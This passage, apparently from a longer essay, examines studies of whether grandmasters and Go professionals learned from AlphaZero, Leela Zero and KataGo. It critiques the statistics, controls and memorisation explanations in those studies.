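Each layer of AlphaZero's network turns a position into a list of numbers, called activations. In the two layers that Schut and colleagues used, the list has 16,384 entries. They assume that a weighted sum of these numbers can measure how strongly a concept is present, and the list of weights is the concept vector, *v*. This is a strong assumption, but McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) had already used it in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* to recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

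For a known concept, a researcher can collect positions that show it and look for weights that pick them out. For a concept that nobody has named, there are no such positions to collect. Schut and colleagues got around this by using AlphaZero's search. In any position, the search ends with a line of play that it rates best and other lines that it rates worse. If a plan lies behind the best line, some quantity should be higher along that line than along a worse one. Let z⁺(t) be the activations after *t* moves of the best line, and z⁻(t) those after *t* moves of the worse line. The method then solves this problem:

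minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every move *t* in the line

Minimising the sum of the weights' absolute values pushes most of them to exactly zero, which keeps irrelevant information out of the concept. A vector of zeros would satisfy all the conditions as written, so a working version must require the left side of each condition to exceed the right by some margin.

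Suppose a layer had only three numbers, and at two moves the best line's activations minus the worse line's were (2, 1, −1) and (2, −1, 3). With a margin of 1, the solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), whose dot product with each difference is exactly 1. The second and third numbers get no weight because each is higher along the best line at one move and lower at the other.

Many vectors can fit a single pair of lines. To narrow these down, Schut and colleagues add worse lines that branch off at later moves, each of which brings more conditions. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reverse the inequality. They skip pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally, because its choice between them may be arbitrary.

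To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late, they took positions from its games in which two versions of it, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. With that gap, the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker. To choose which layers of the network to search, they fed it 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games, and counted the independent directions in which the activations varied. Layer 19 had 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games. Layer 23, which feeds the choice of move, had 6,771 and 6,544. These differences of 3 to 5% suggest that AlphaZero's games contain something extra, but they do not show that it is useful.

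### Which concepts are teachable and new

Many vectors found this way describe ideas that people already know or fit only a single position. Two filters removed most of them.

The teachability filter tests whether another AI can learn a concept from examples. For each concept, Schut and colleagues used the latest saved version of AlphaZero from earlier in its training that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the example positions. They trained this earlier version on some of the examples, adjusting its move probabilities towards the final version's, and tested it on unseen examples. For comparison, they trained the same earlier version on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The versions trained on a concept's examples learned it much faster. After 50 passes through a small set of positions, they reached a level on the concept that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and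 250,000 training steps of self-play. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The AI pupils taught with a concept's examples also improved more on random positions than those taught with random positions. The examples were evidently good chess lessons in general, so improvement on them, by AI or human pupils, may not have come from the one concept they were supposed to teach.

The novelty filter compares a concept with what AlphaZero's games and human games contain. From each set of games, Schut and colleagues extracted the main directions in which the activations vary. They then tried to rebuild the concept vector from *k* of the human directions, h₁ to h_k, and from *k* of AlphaZero's, a₁ to a_k:

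novelty = min ‖v − (β₁h₁ + … + β_k h_k)‖² − min ‖v − (γ₁a₁ + … + γ_k a_k)‖²

Each term is the error that remains with the best possible coefficients, β or γ. A positive score means that AlphaZero's directions describe the concept better than the human ones do. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every *k* tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

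The filter for new concepts can show only that an idea rarely appears in human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them. A grandmaster may still know the idea but seldom get the chance to play it, or may reject it at the board because it looks too risky.

### The lessons and the scores

The puzzles came from the remaining vectors. A position is an example of a concept if, at every move, AlphaZero's best line scores higher on the concept's vector than a worse line does. The puzzle is to find AlphaZero's move. In one puzzle, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened king, and most players would capture a pawn or piece on h5 with the rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

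Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post about the preprint, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the published scores are anonymous. Each player worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones. There were three phases:

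- In Phase 1, the grandmasters solved four puzzles for each concept without help.
- In Phase 2, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's best lines. Nobody told them what the concept was or which puzzles belonged together.
- In Phase 3, they solved about four new puzzles for each concept, again without help.

Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles between Phases 1 and 3 at random. They also asked the players to write down their thinking, and the preprint's scoring rule counted the right move as wrong if the reasoning behind it was wrong. The preprint gave the results only as percentages, while the 2025 version prints the counts:

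| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint reported 44% for the fourth player, which would be 7 of 16 puzzles. The 2025 version still lists that player's improvement as 6 percentage points, which also fits 16 puzzles and not 15. The discrepancy hardly affects the total.

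All four players improved, which would happen by luck one time in 16 if each had been equally likely to get better or worse. If we treat each puzzle as an independent trial, the overall rise of 22 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 40 points. The rise was therefore probably real, but it could be anywhere from trivial to very large. Five of the eleven additional solutions came from Grandmaster 1. The other three players together went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, a rise of 16 points with an interval from −5 to 38, so their results alone are consistent with no real improvement.

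Schut and colleagues also analysed the scores by concept and found that the players did better after the lesson on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. They report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small if it is the usual one across the 13 concepts. The changes are whole numbers that add up to 11, and the least spread-out set that fits these results is five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one, three zeros and two losses of one. Even that set has a standard error of about 0.32. The average gain would then lie between 0.15 and 1.5 puzzles out of four, which only narrowly excludes zero.

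### The bishop move to g5

The best-documented success starts with a puzzle in which the grandmaster chose 9.Be3, a natural move that develops the bishop and helps control the centre. AlphaZero plays 9.Bg5, attacking along a different diagonal. If Black chases the bishop away with 9...h6, the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after 9.Be3, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. White benefits from this difference, even though it in effect gives Black a free move.

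The gain appears five moves later, in a line that AlphaZero calculated: 10...O-O 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 Ng4 13.hxg4 Bxd4 14.Bxd4. White has given up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, worth seven. White is better because Black's pawn on h6 leaves the king exposed, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7. Players have long provoked weaknesses like this, but it is unusual to do so to make a queen sacrifice work several moves later.

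The answer to another puzzle for the same concept is 21.Qd2, a quiet queen move that prepares to push a pawn to b4. The push sacrifices the pawn and opens lines near White's own king on b1. The grandmaster missed this too, and called the plan "not natural" after seeing the solution. Schut and colleagues tentatively describe the common idea as using tactical threats to achieve long-term positional goals, often by moving pieces to better squares. When they examined how the concept vector relates to those of known concepts, they found links to gaining space and to recapturing material.

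This player solved none of the four puzzles on the concept in Phase 1 and two of four in Phase 3. Two of the later puzzles shown in the preprint have the answers 24.Bb3 and 22...Bc6. Remembering Bg5 would not help with either, because the squares and the stage of the game are different and one of the moves is Black's. But a player might also do well on such puzzles by learning something much cruder, such as that the answer is often a quiet move that captures nothing. The rise from none to two could also be luck. A player with a 25% chance on every puzzle would solve none of the first four and at least two of the next four about 8% of the time, so luck alone should produce about one such case among 13 concepts.

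Schut and colleagues also describe a failure, on a puzzle where judging the move 18.a4 meant weighing an advantage in space against material. Every grandmaster knows that having more room for one's pieces can make up for a missing pawn. They would need to learn how much material the extra space is worth in positions of this type, and four worked examples may be too few to teach that. AlphaZero generally puts less weight on material than people do. Schut and colleagues suspect that human players have firm prior beliefs about which considerations matter in which positions, and if so, the grandmasters would also have to unlearn some of those beliefs.

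The Lichess post gives a different reason to doubt the successes. It argues that strong players often know the idea, and even spot it in the position, but reject the move because they miss something deep in the calculation, which would mean that AlphaZero mostly calculates better. In the queen sacrifice, for example, a grandmaster who overlooked 13.hxg4 would see no reason to provoke h6.

The objection weakens the claim that the concepts were new more than the claim that the players learned something. Studying a dozen solutions should not make a world champion calculate better, yet the scores went up. The solutions may have taught the players when an idea they already had is worth calculating. Such knowledge helps players choose correctly in unfamiliar positions, so it counts as a concept even if the ideas behind it are old.

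### What else could have raised the scores

The players are unlikely to have improved by remembering answers or relying on AI, because the Phase 3 puzzles were new and they had no AI to help them. The scoring rule also made lucky guesses less likely to count, but judging a player's reasoning takes discretion, and a scorer who knows which phase an answer comes from may mark later answers more generously. It is harder to separate the effect of learning a specific concept from everything else that might help someone on a second set of difficult puzzles.

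The most obvious possibility is that the grandmasters learned to expect strange moves. All the puzzles came from positions where even two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, and the solutions often went against normal principles. After a dozen of them, a grandmaster may conclude that the natural move is usually wrong and look harder at odd ones. The grandmaster would then have learned something about the puzzles, much as Clara learned that her engine misjudges locked positions. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility. They argue that elite players should be harder to influence because they search for non-obvious ideas anyway, but say the size of the effect is unclear.

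A control group for the grandmasters, like the AI pupils trained on random positions, would have helped to settle this. Recruiting four more world champions would have been difficult, but because each player studied different concepts, the researchers could have given every player some Phase 3 puzzles from another player's concepts. If Grandmaster 1 had improved as much on Grandmaster 2's concepts as on his own, the cause would have been practice or a general expectation of odd moves.

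Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles also varied in difficulty. The random split prevents systematic bias towards easier puzzles in Phase 3, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set can easily be harder than the other by chance. They also say that overthinking may have affected individual answers.

An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the results measure how often players agreed with AlphaZero. This scoring rule makes little difference in the puzzle with the queen retreat to c1, where only one plan keeps the advantage. It may matter more in other puzzles, but for privacy reasons the individual answers are not public, so nobody outside the team can rescore them for decision quality.

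The test also included no positions where the concept seemed to apply but didn't. The 9.Bg5 line could provide a good one, because a single pawn decides whether the queen sacrifice wins or loses. With the pawn on h7 it loses, so a player who understood the idea would avoid the sacrifice, while one who had only learned to favor sacrifices might still play it. Nobody tested the players again months later or looked for the ideas in their tournament games, so it is unknown whether the improvement lasted.

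Schut and colleagues are more cautious in the 2025 abstract than in the preprint. They call the human study preliminary and its result a proof of concept, and they say a larger study is needed before anyone draws statistical conclusions. That seems right. The scores make it more likely than not that the grandmasters took something general from AlphaZero's solutions, but are much weaker evidence that they learned the 13 particular concepts the method extracted.

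### Work since the grandmaster study

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication with grandmasters, although the puzzles are public. Later researchers have mostly tried to put engines' ideas into words. Press and Golubev report that Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) turned engine lines into written plans and tested whether people and language models could use them when the opponent replied differently. This resembles the test of facing an opponent who leaves the known line.

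Press and Golubev built a test for explanations. From each of 100 master-level positions, they used the engine Stockfish to generate three groups of later positions. Positives follow the best move and keep its advantage. Negatives follow a weaker move. "Nearby negatives" serve as lures. They start out like the positives, but then the player with the advantage makes a mistake and loses it, leaving a board that looks much the same. An explanation must be a yes-or-no rule about the board, and its score is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. In one example, the rule "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the positives from the negatives, but it was also true of the nearby negative, so it could not be the reason for the advantage.

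Leading language models did badly when Press and Golubev asked them for explanations. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.1%, mostly because its rules described incidental details such as the square a queen stood on. When the model first built a collection of general rules and checked each one against 200,000 positions, it scored 29.6%. The same three groups of positions would be a good test for a grandmaster who claims to understand an engine's plan.

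They also asked 15 titled players to choose between pairs of explanations. Two players judging the same pair agreed only 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The players preferred the higher-scoring explanation in 61% of cases, but nobody tested whether reading the explanations improved anyone's chess. Strong players evidently differ a good deal over what explains a move, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the four grandmasters' praise of AlphaZero's ideas as "clever" and "very nice".

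### Chess960 as a test of transfer

A grandmaster has seen so many positions from ordinary chess that even a new puzzle may match a familiar pattern. Chess960, also known as Fischer Random Chess, makes this less likely. The pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 arrangements, the same for both sides, with the bishops on opposite colours and the king between the rooks. Memorised openings become useless, but the pieces move as usual and general ideas such as controlling the centre still apply.

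Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, applied this test to an engine, a network that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without search. They trained simple classifiers on ordinary positions to tell from the network's activations whether a position showed a given human concept. They then tested the classifiers on 240 positions from Chess960 games, 40 for each of six concepts. One type of classifier was a sparse vector like those Schut and colleagues used, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 72% for knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away) and from 77% to 73% for control of the centre.

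Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and lacks an abstract understanding of the concepts. Their results support a milder conclusion. They describe the drop as 10 to 20%, but across the six concepts and three types of classifier it ranges from about 1 to 12 percentage points and averages less than 8. If guessing would score 50%, the classifier for knight outposts kept two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. The drop may also be partly due to how the classifiers were trained. A classifier trained only on ordinary positions can rely on features typical of those positions, even if the network represents the concept more generally.

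Results from actual play are mixed too. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar network and entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. On the website Lichess, against people and other programs, its ratings in the two games were almost equal, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest the results differ because Stockfish searches the same way in both games, while people can't use their memorised openings in Chess960. A rating only compares a player with its opponents, so the network may have played worse in Chess960 along with its human opponents.

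Grandmasters would probably also do worse in Chess960, with or without lessons from AlphaZero, so a low score there would prove little. A researcher would have to teach a concept with ordinary positions, test the players without AI help on both ordinary and Chess960 positions, and compare them with a control group that had studied unrelated AlphaZero games. Suppose the taught players gained 20 percentage points more than the controls on ordinary puzzles. If they also gained 18 points more on Chess960 puzzles, their knowledge would not depend much on familiar arrangements of pieces. If they gained only 3 points more, they had probably learned narrower patterns, which might still help them win games in ordinary chess.

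Researchers would first have to check with an engine that the idea works in the Chess960 positions. Otherwise, the players might fail because the idea does not work there. The positions should also come from early in the game, since after 20 or 30 moves many Chess960 games look much like ordinary ones.

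## How much did Go professionals improve after AI, and what did they need to see?

The grandmaster study used 103 answers from four people. Go offers far more data, because professional game records go back decades and an engine can grade every move in them. Researchers can compare how well professionals played before and after strong engines appeared, but they have to infer what caused the difference, because nobody taught these players a particular idea and then tested them on it.

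### Grading a move

The usual grade for a move is the Δ introduced earlier, the engine's value for its own best move minus its value for the human's move. If the engine's move would give Black a 55% win rate and the professional's move gives 52%, the professional loses three percentage points. If the professional's next three moves lose 0, 0.5 and 6.5 points, the average loss over the four moves is 2.5 points, and most of it comes from the last move. Averages in real games also depend heavily on a few bad moves.

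A point of territory has no fixed price in win rate. Only the winner counts, so a lost point matters to the extent that it might change who wins. A simple model makes this concrete. Let L be the lead in points that the engine expects at the end of the game, and σ the typical amount by which the real result differs from that forecast. If the differences follow a bell curve, then

win rate = Φ(L / σ)

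where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Early in the game σ is large, say 8 points. A player who is half a point ahead and makes a one-point mistake goes from 52.5% to 47.5%, a loss of 5 percentage points. Near the end σ might be 0.75, and the same mistake takes the player from about 75% to 25%. But a player who is 20 points ahead goes only from 99.4% to 99.1% early in the game, and loses practically nothing late in the game.

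The values of σ are invented, but they reproduce the figures in *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020), where losing one point lowers the win rate by perhaps 5% early in the game and 50% late. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen also describe a game in which Black starts with a large handicap and gradually loses it. Black's win rate stays above 90% until the lead is gone and then collapses, so the last small mistake looks far worse than the others, although it was not.

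Newer engines also estimate the score, and Egri-Nagy and Törmänen prefer to grade moves in points, but the average loss per move depends on the kind of game as well as the player's skill. According to *The cost of passing* (2022), professionals can lose an average of 0.6 points a move or more in games with a lot of fighting, while intermediate amateurs can lose only 0.4 in peaceful games. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) counted a move as an error if it lost more than three points. By that standard, programs in computer tournaments erred on 21% of their moves and human professionals on 5%. The programs gave up points freely once they were winning, and played on in hopeless positions where a human would have resigned. When Cerioli and colleagues counted moves only until either side's win rate passed 90%, the error rates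 fell to 2.1% for the programs and 4.4% for the professionals.

The two main studies of professionals' improvement both use win rate. They concentrate on the early part of the game, where win rate distorts least. All 200 recent professional games in Cerioli and colleagues' sample were still undecided at move 35.

### Before and after the engines

*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) graded about 1.36 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. For each move, the engine Leela Zero chose its own move and evaluated both. The professionals' moves lost an average of 3.52 percentage points of win probability compared with Leela Zero's, but half lost less than 1.7.

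The researchers divided the games into three periods. The first ended on 15 March 2016, when AlphaGo finished its match against Lee Sedol. During the second, players could study AlphaGo's moves but could not run the program themselves. The third began on 25 October 2017 with the release of Leela Zero, which anyone could run at home.

The gap between the professionals and the engine barely changed in the second period. It narrowed markedly in the third, but only over each player's first 50 moves. A month-by-month analysis comparing players with their own earlier results showed the same pattern, with the gap narrowing gradually after Leela Zero's release. Shin and colleagues conclude that the professionals learned little from AlphaGo's "actions" and began to learn when they could observe an AI's "reasoning processes".

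South Korea's military service gave them a further comparison. Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29, and players in the army had little time for Go and no computer powerful enough to run the engines. Shin and colleagues compared the change in these players' early moves with the change among players who were free to study:

| Period | Extra reduction in the gap for players with access | Standard error |
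|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's moves only | 0.076 points | 0.133 |
| Open-source engines | 0.278 points | 0.094 |

Only the second figure is clearly above zero, but the two do not differ clearly from each other. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from a gain of 0.34 points to a loss of 0.18, so it includes the gain that came with the engines. This comparison supports the claim that access to engines helped, but it is weak evidence that AlphaGo's moves did not help.

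### What an engine adds to a list of moves

"Reasoning processes" overstates what the players saw. A program such as Lizzie, which displays Leela Zero's output on a board, marks the engine's candidate moves and gives a win rate for each. It also shows the engine's predicted line of play and a graph of the win rate over the whole game. It does not label a group as weak or a wall as facing the wrong way. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) write in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* that AI does not yet explain why one choice is better than another.

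Players can still work out reasons from such a display. Someone who doubts the engine's move can try a different one, see how much worse the engine rates it, and follow the line that punishes it. They can then add a supporting stone nearby and check whether the punishment still works. In this way they can find out within seconds what would have to be different for their move to work, and they can repeat the test as often as they like. After AlphaGo's match, by contrast, professionals argued heatedly about the purpose of its moves and had no way to settle the question.

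The engine is equally useful to someone who only wants to memorise, because it recommends a reply to every deviation, which a published game does not. Shin and colleagues recommend AI whose output people can understand over AI whose output they must memorise without understanding, but their results don't show whether the professionals understood the AI's moves or only memorised them.

Another possible explanation for the timing is that professionals needed a year or two to absorb AlphaGo's style, in which case they would have improved in late 2017 even without Leela Zero. The players in the army are some evidence against this, since the same amount of time passed for them and their gap stayed roughly flat. But they also had less time to think about AlphaGo's games. Shin and colleagues found no significant effect of military service on players who served in 2015, but there was no new style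 to learn that year, so this result doesn't show whether service kept later players from absorbing AlphaGo's.

The amount of AI play and feedback available may also matter. After the five games against Lee, AlphaGo won 64 online games against top players, but DeepMind did not publish 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself until May 2017. Professionals therefore had about 120 games to study, many of them for only a few months of the second period. Part of the difference between the periods is that a professional with an engine at home could get an evaluation of every move in all of their own games.

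Separating these explanations would take an experiment. It could give three groups of professionals the same positions for the same number of hours, one with the engine's moves alone, one with win rates added, and one with freedom to try out alternatives. Callaway and colleagues report the closest existing result, in which feedback on planning helped amateurs in a different game and feedback on moves did not. The evidence from Go shows that the AlphaGo games professionals had did not noticeably improve their average move in the time they had them. It does not establish the broader claim that moves alone teach little.

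### The first thirty moves

Choi and colleagues studied a larger group of players but only the first 30 moves of each game. They had Leela Zero grade 749,190 moves from 24,973 major games that 1,241 professionals from several countries played from 2015 to 2019. Before strong engines were public, a professional's move in this phase lost 2.47 percentage points on average. Afterwards the average loss was 0.756 points smaller, a drop of about 30%.

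Choi and colleagues date the change to February 2017, eight months earlier than Shin and colleagues do. An update that month added a learning method similar to AlphaGo's to Leela, a forerunner of Leela Zero. Choi and colleagues regard the updated Leela as the first public program to surpass the best professionals. By their dating, players had a strong engine for the last part of the period Shin and colleagues treat as moves-only. The two results are still compatible, because the improvement started small. Choi and colleagues put it at 0.222 points in the first full quarter after the update, including 0.07 from a slow upward trend that had begun earlier. It then grew by about 0.12 points every quarter.

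Choi and colleagues found that players made 33.7% fewer serious errors, defined as moves after which a player's win rate is at least 10 percentage points lower than after the player's previous move. The worst drop in a game shrank by 21.9%. Their figures suggest that most of the gain came from slightly better choices on many moves, although they present these two changes as the main ways players improved. Serious errors were already rare this early in the game, at roughly one for every six games a professional played. An improvement of 0.756 points per move adds up to about 11 points over a player's 15 moves, while the worst drop became only 1.4 points smaller.

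The improvement is also smaller in practice than it looks on the engine's scale. In Choi and colleagues' data, a player whose average move was one point better, which adds up to 15 points over the opening, won only 2.6 percentage points more often. Humans don't play the rest of the game at the engine's level, so their later mistakes outweigh most opening advantages.

### Who improved

Choi and colleagues did not know who used an engine or how much, so they compared groups that probably differed in how much they used one. The loss per move fell by 0.203 to 0.268 points more for players under 27 than for older players, depending on the statistical model, and the two groups' trends had not diverged beforehand. When young professionals faced older ones, they won 53.1% of games in 2015–2016 and 58.5% in 2017–2019. Players from China and South Korea improved more than those from Japan, where interest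 in AlphaGo was much lower. Even the top tenth of players improved by up to 44.8%, compared with up to 49.3% for the weakest fifth.

The age comparison probably understates the effect of the engines, since older players used them too. It also provides little evidence about how younger players learned. They may have been more willing to question old principles, or they may have spent more time using the engines and remembered more of what they saw.

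Choi and colleagues also counted how often players chose the engine's move. Younger players pulled ahead of older ones by 3.1 percentage points in matching its first choice, but by only 1.8 points in choosing one of its top five. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that players learned from the engine, and it is hard to explain otherwise. The pattern also looks a little like recall, because players relying on memory would favour the engine's exact move over others that serve the same purpose. But the difference is small, and strong players already choose a top-five move so often that they have less room to improve on that measure.

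Choi and colleagues also checked Crazy Stone, a much weaker program, and found that its 2015 version had no measurable effect on professionals' moves. They infer that players gained from the newer engines' superior play, not just from extra practice against a computer. But by the ratings they give, just under 2,000 for Crazy Stone and about 3,800 for the best humans, the program would beat a top professional about once in 30,000 games, so few professionals can have spent much time practising against it. The result shows that a very weak program doesn't help, but not whether a program of roughly human strength would have.

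### What the ban on engines excludes

Professional tournaments forbid players from consulting an engine during a game, so the improvement is in unaided play. Clara would play no better under these rules than she did before engines existed.

Cheating is unlikely to account for much of the improvement, because both sets of data end by March 2020, when most players still played in person with other people watching. Shin and colleagues examined a 13-year-old professional who confessed to using an engine in a September 2020 match that was held online because of the pandemic. Over the first 50 moves, she lost 1.02 points a move in that match, compared with 2.35 in her 51 other professional games.

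The ban doesn't rule out recall. Anna can study the engine's answers on Monday and reproduce them on Tuesday without breaking any rule or knowing what the moves are for. Memory should help most in the first 30 moves, because openings and corner joseki recur from game to game. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, said that he used an engine to learn the win rate of individual moves and to predict what opponents would play early in the game. Chess grandmasters have long prepared for opponents in this second way. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined whether the gains amount to more than this, using games that went back to 1950.

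### Where in the game the gains lie

The two studies count moves differently. Choi and colleagues' first 30 moves include both players' stones, so each player contributes 15. Shin and colleagues count each player's moves separately, so their first 50 cover about the first 100 moves of the game, well beyond most joseki. They found no visible improvement in each player's 51st to 140th moves compared with the years before AlphaGo.

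Choi and colleagues repeated their comparison of younger and older players over longer and longer stretches of the game. Younger players improved more than older players by 0.203 points a move over moves 1–30 and by 0.050 points a move over moves 1–180. The first 30 moves account for most of the second figure. If every game had lasted 180 moves, the difference over moves 31–180 alone would be about 0.02 points a move, a tenth of the difference over moves 1–30.

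Win rate makes the later figures harder to interpret, because they combine decided games with close ones. The same problem affects the shape of Shin and colleagues' curve for a typical game. The professionals' losses rose until somewhere between each player's 31st and 60th moves and then fell, which the researchers suggest is because choosing a move becomes easier as the board fills up. But when Cerioli and colleagues counted errors in points, and only in games that were still undecided, the professionals' error rate kept rising. They made almost no errors of more than three points in the first 40 moves of a game, but the rate was 5 to 10% between moves 80 and 150 and close to 15% between moves 170 and 190.

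## Are the gains in Go more than memorised openings?

If professionals had learned the way Anna does, most of their gains would come early in the game, and most do. But Shin and colleagues concluded in their 2023 study that memory could not fully explain the gains. Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, a competitive Go player, reviewed the same evidence in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* and thought that memory probably was the explanation.

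### Quality and novelty since 1950

Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo to simulate 10,000 continuations for each move, and graded the move by how far its win rate fell below that of KataGo's own choice. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, counting both players' moves, because their earlier work had found the gains near the start. Decision quality barely changed for 66 years, then rose after 2016–2017.

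They also measured novelty. In each game they found the first move at which the sequence of moves differed from every earlier game on record, and computed

novelty = 60 − (number of the first new move)

A game that repeats a known sequence for nine moves and leaves it on move 10 scores 50. The score should fall gradually over the decades, because each year's games add to the known sequences. It did fall until the engines arrived, and then it rose sharply.

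The study's title says that AI can improve decisions "by increasing novelty", but the new moves themselves account for only a small part of the improvement. After the engines arrived, ordinary moves improved by 0.60 percentage points of win rate and new moves by 1.11. New moves had been 0.61 points worse than known ones and were still 0.09 points worse afterwards, although Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reported that they had become better. By the study's definition, a game has just one new move in its first 60, and that move accounts for about 3% of the total improvement. This figure excludes any benefit from the moves that follow the new move.

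### Five tests of memorisation

Shin and colleagues worked out what the records should look like if players had only memorised the engine's moves, and checked five predictions:

| What they examined | If players had only memorised | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of moves that differ from KataGo's first choice | No improvement, because a player who had memorised the engine's move would have played it | A similar improvement |
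| Quality at different stages of the game | Improvement in moves 1–20 and little after that | Improvement in moves 1–20 and also in moves 21–50 |
| Quality of replies just after the opponent departs from the engine's choices | No improvement, because the reply lies outside the memorised line | Improvement |
| Novelty, using only new moves that differ from KataGo's first choice | No jump | A similar jump |
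| Novelty, after adding 600,000 moves of engine-against-engine play to the records from before AlphaGo | A smaller jump, because moves that humans copied would no longer count as new | Hardly any change |

By move 21, 99% of the recorded games no longer follow any known sequence of moves. Shin and colleagues argue that a player then faces a board nobody has seen before, so they cannot have memorised the best move. The researchers therefore set out to examine moves 21–60, but the improvement they report stops at move 50.

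About 40% of all the moves matched KataGo's first choice, which left 60% for the check on moves that differ. The 40% doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from memory, because for 66 of the 71 years in the records there was no superhuman engine to copy. A master who matched KataGo in 1960 had worked the move out or learned it from other people.

### A new board made of old corners

In chess, a change anywhere on the board can alter the best move, so a player who leaves the known line faces an unfamiliar position. Vazquez Nuñez argues that Go is different because players fill the corners and sides first, the corners are far apart, and the centre stays empty for a long time. Players memorise sequences for one corner at a time and never try to memorise whole boards.

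Suppose that Anna also plays Go and has Black. The players use moves 1 to 4 to put one stone in each corner. On move 5 she approaches White's stone in the lower left, starting an eight-move joseki that ends with White's move 12. They do the same in the upper left (moves 13–20), the upper right (21–28) and the lower right (29–36). If professionals know 20 sequences for a corner, they can fill the four corners in 20⁴ = 160,000 ways, not counting the different orders in which they might play the corners. Shin and colleagues had about 98,000 games, so the board after move 36 is very likely to be new, even though Anna needed only 20 memorised sequences.

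Vazquez Nuñez gives a real case from a recent practice game, also at move 36. The game had matched none of the 80,000 games in a database since move 7. But each move so far was one that the player had memorised for that part of the board.

Two more moves make Anna look even stronger. On move 22, White picks a branch that the engine rates slightly below its favourite, but Anna has studied that branch too and gives the recommended reply. On move 29, she begins a joseki she learned from the engine, although the engine slightly prefers another one here. Vazquez Nuñez reports that there are almost always more than ten early moves that engines and professionals regard as about equally good, and that professionals know many of them. So Anna has relied entirely on memory to play a good move that differs from the engine's, a good reply to White's departure from the engine's favourite, and a string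 of good moves after move 20.

Vazquez Nuñez also objects that the first 60 moves are the wrong moves to study. A full game lasts around 240 moves. By this account, a player in a typical tournament game makes no more than five to ten real decisions before move 60, and these matter less on average than later ones. If players understood the patterns they took from the engine, they should also play better after those patterns end.

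This is one player's description of how experts think, and a weaker or stronger player might count the decisions differently. But the main point about corners holds either way, because any measure that compares whole boards will count a new combination of familiar parts as a new position.

### Which tests survive

Besides the problem of nearly equal moves, the check on moves that differ from KataGo's first choice fails because memorisation changes which moves are left in the comparison. Suppose a player matched the engine in four of ten positions and lost 1, 1, 2, 2, 6 and 6 percentage points in the others, an average of 3. If the player then memorises the engine's answers to the two worst positions and learns nothing else, the four moves that still differ lose 1.5 points on average. Memorisation alone has halved the average loss among differing moves.

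The check on replies is promising but needs to be stricter. Many departures are nearly as good as the engine's move, and anyone who studies with an engine sees the answers to those too. Many departures may also come very early. Shin and colleagues describe an opponent who "first deviates" from a series of engine moves, which happens on move 3 in their illustration. If every move had a 40% chance of matching, fewer than 3% of games would still be following the engine after four moves. The board is almost empty then, and replies are easiest to memorise. A better test would use only departures later in the game that lose the opponent a point or more and have no obvious punishment.

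Neither novelty check does much to rule out memorised corner sequences. A new whole-board sequence can begin with a memorised move that happens to be KataGo's third choice. The added engine games contain 600,000 moves, or about 10,000 games of 60 moves each. Those games could contain every popular corner sequence hundreds of times and still cover at most 6% of the 160,000 combinations in Anna's example. This check rules out only that professionals were replaying whole openings from engine games, which Vazquez Nuñez says Go players don't do anyway.

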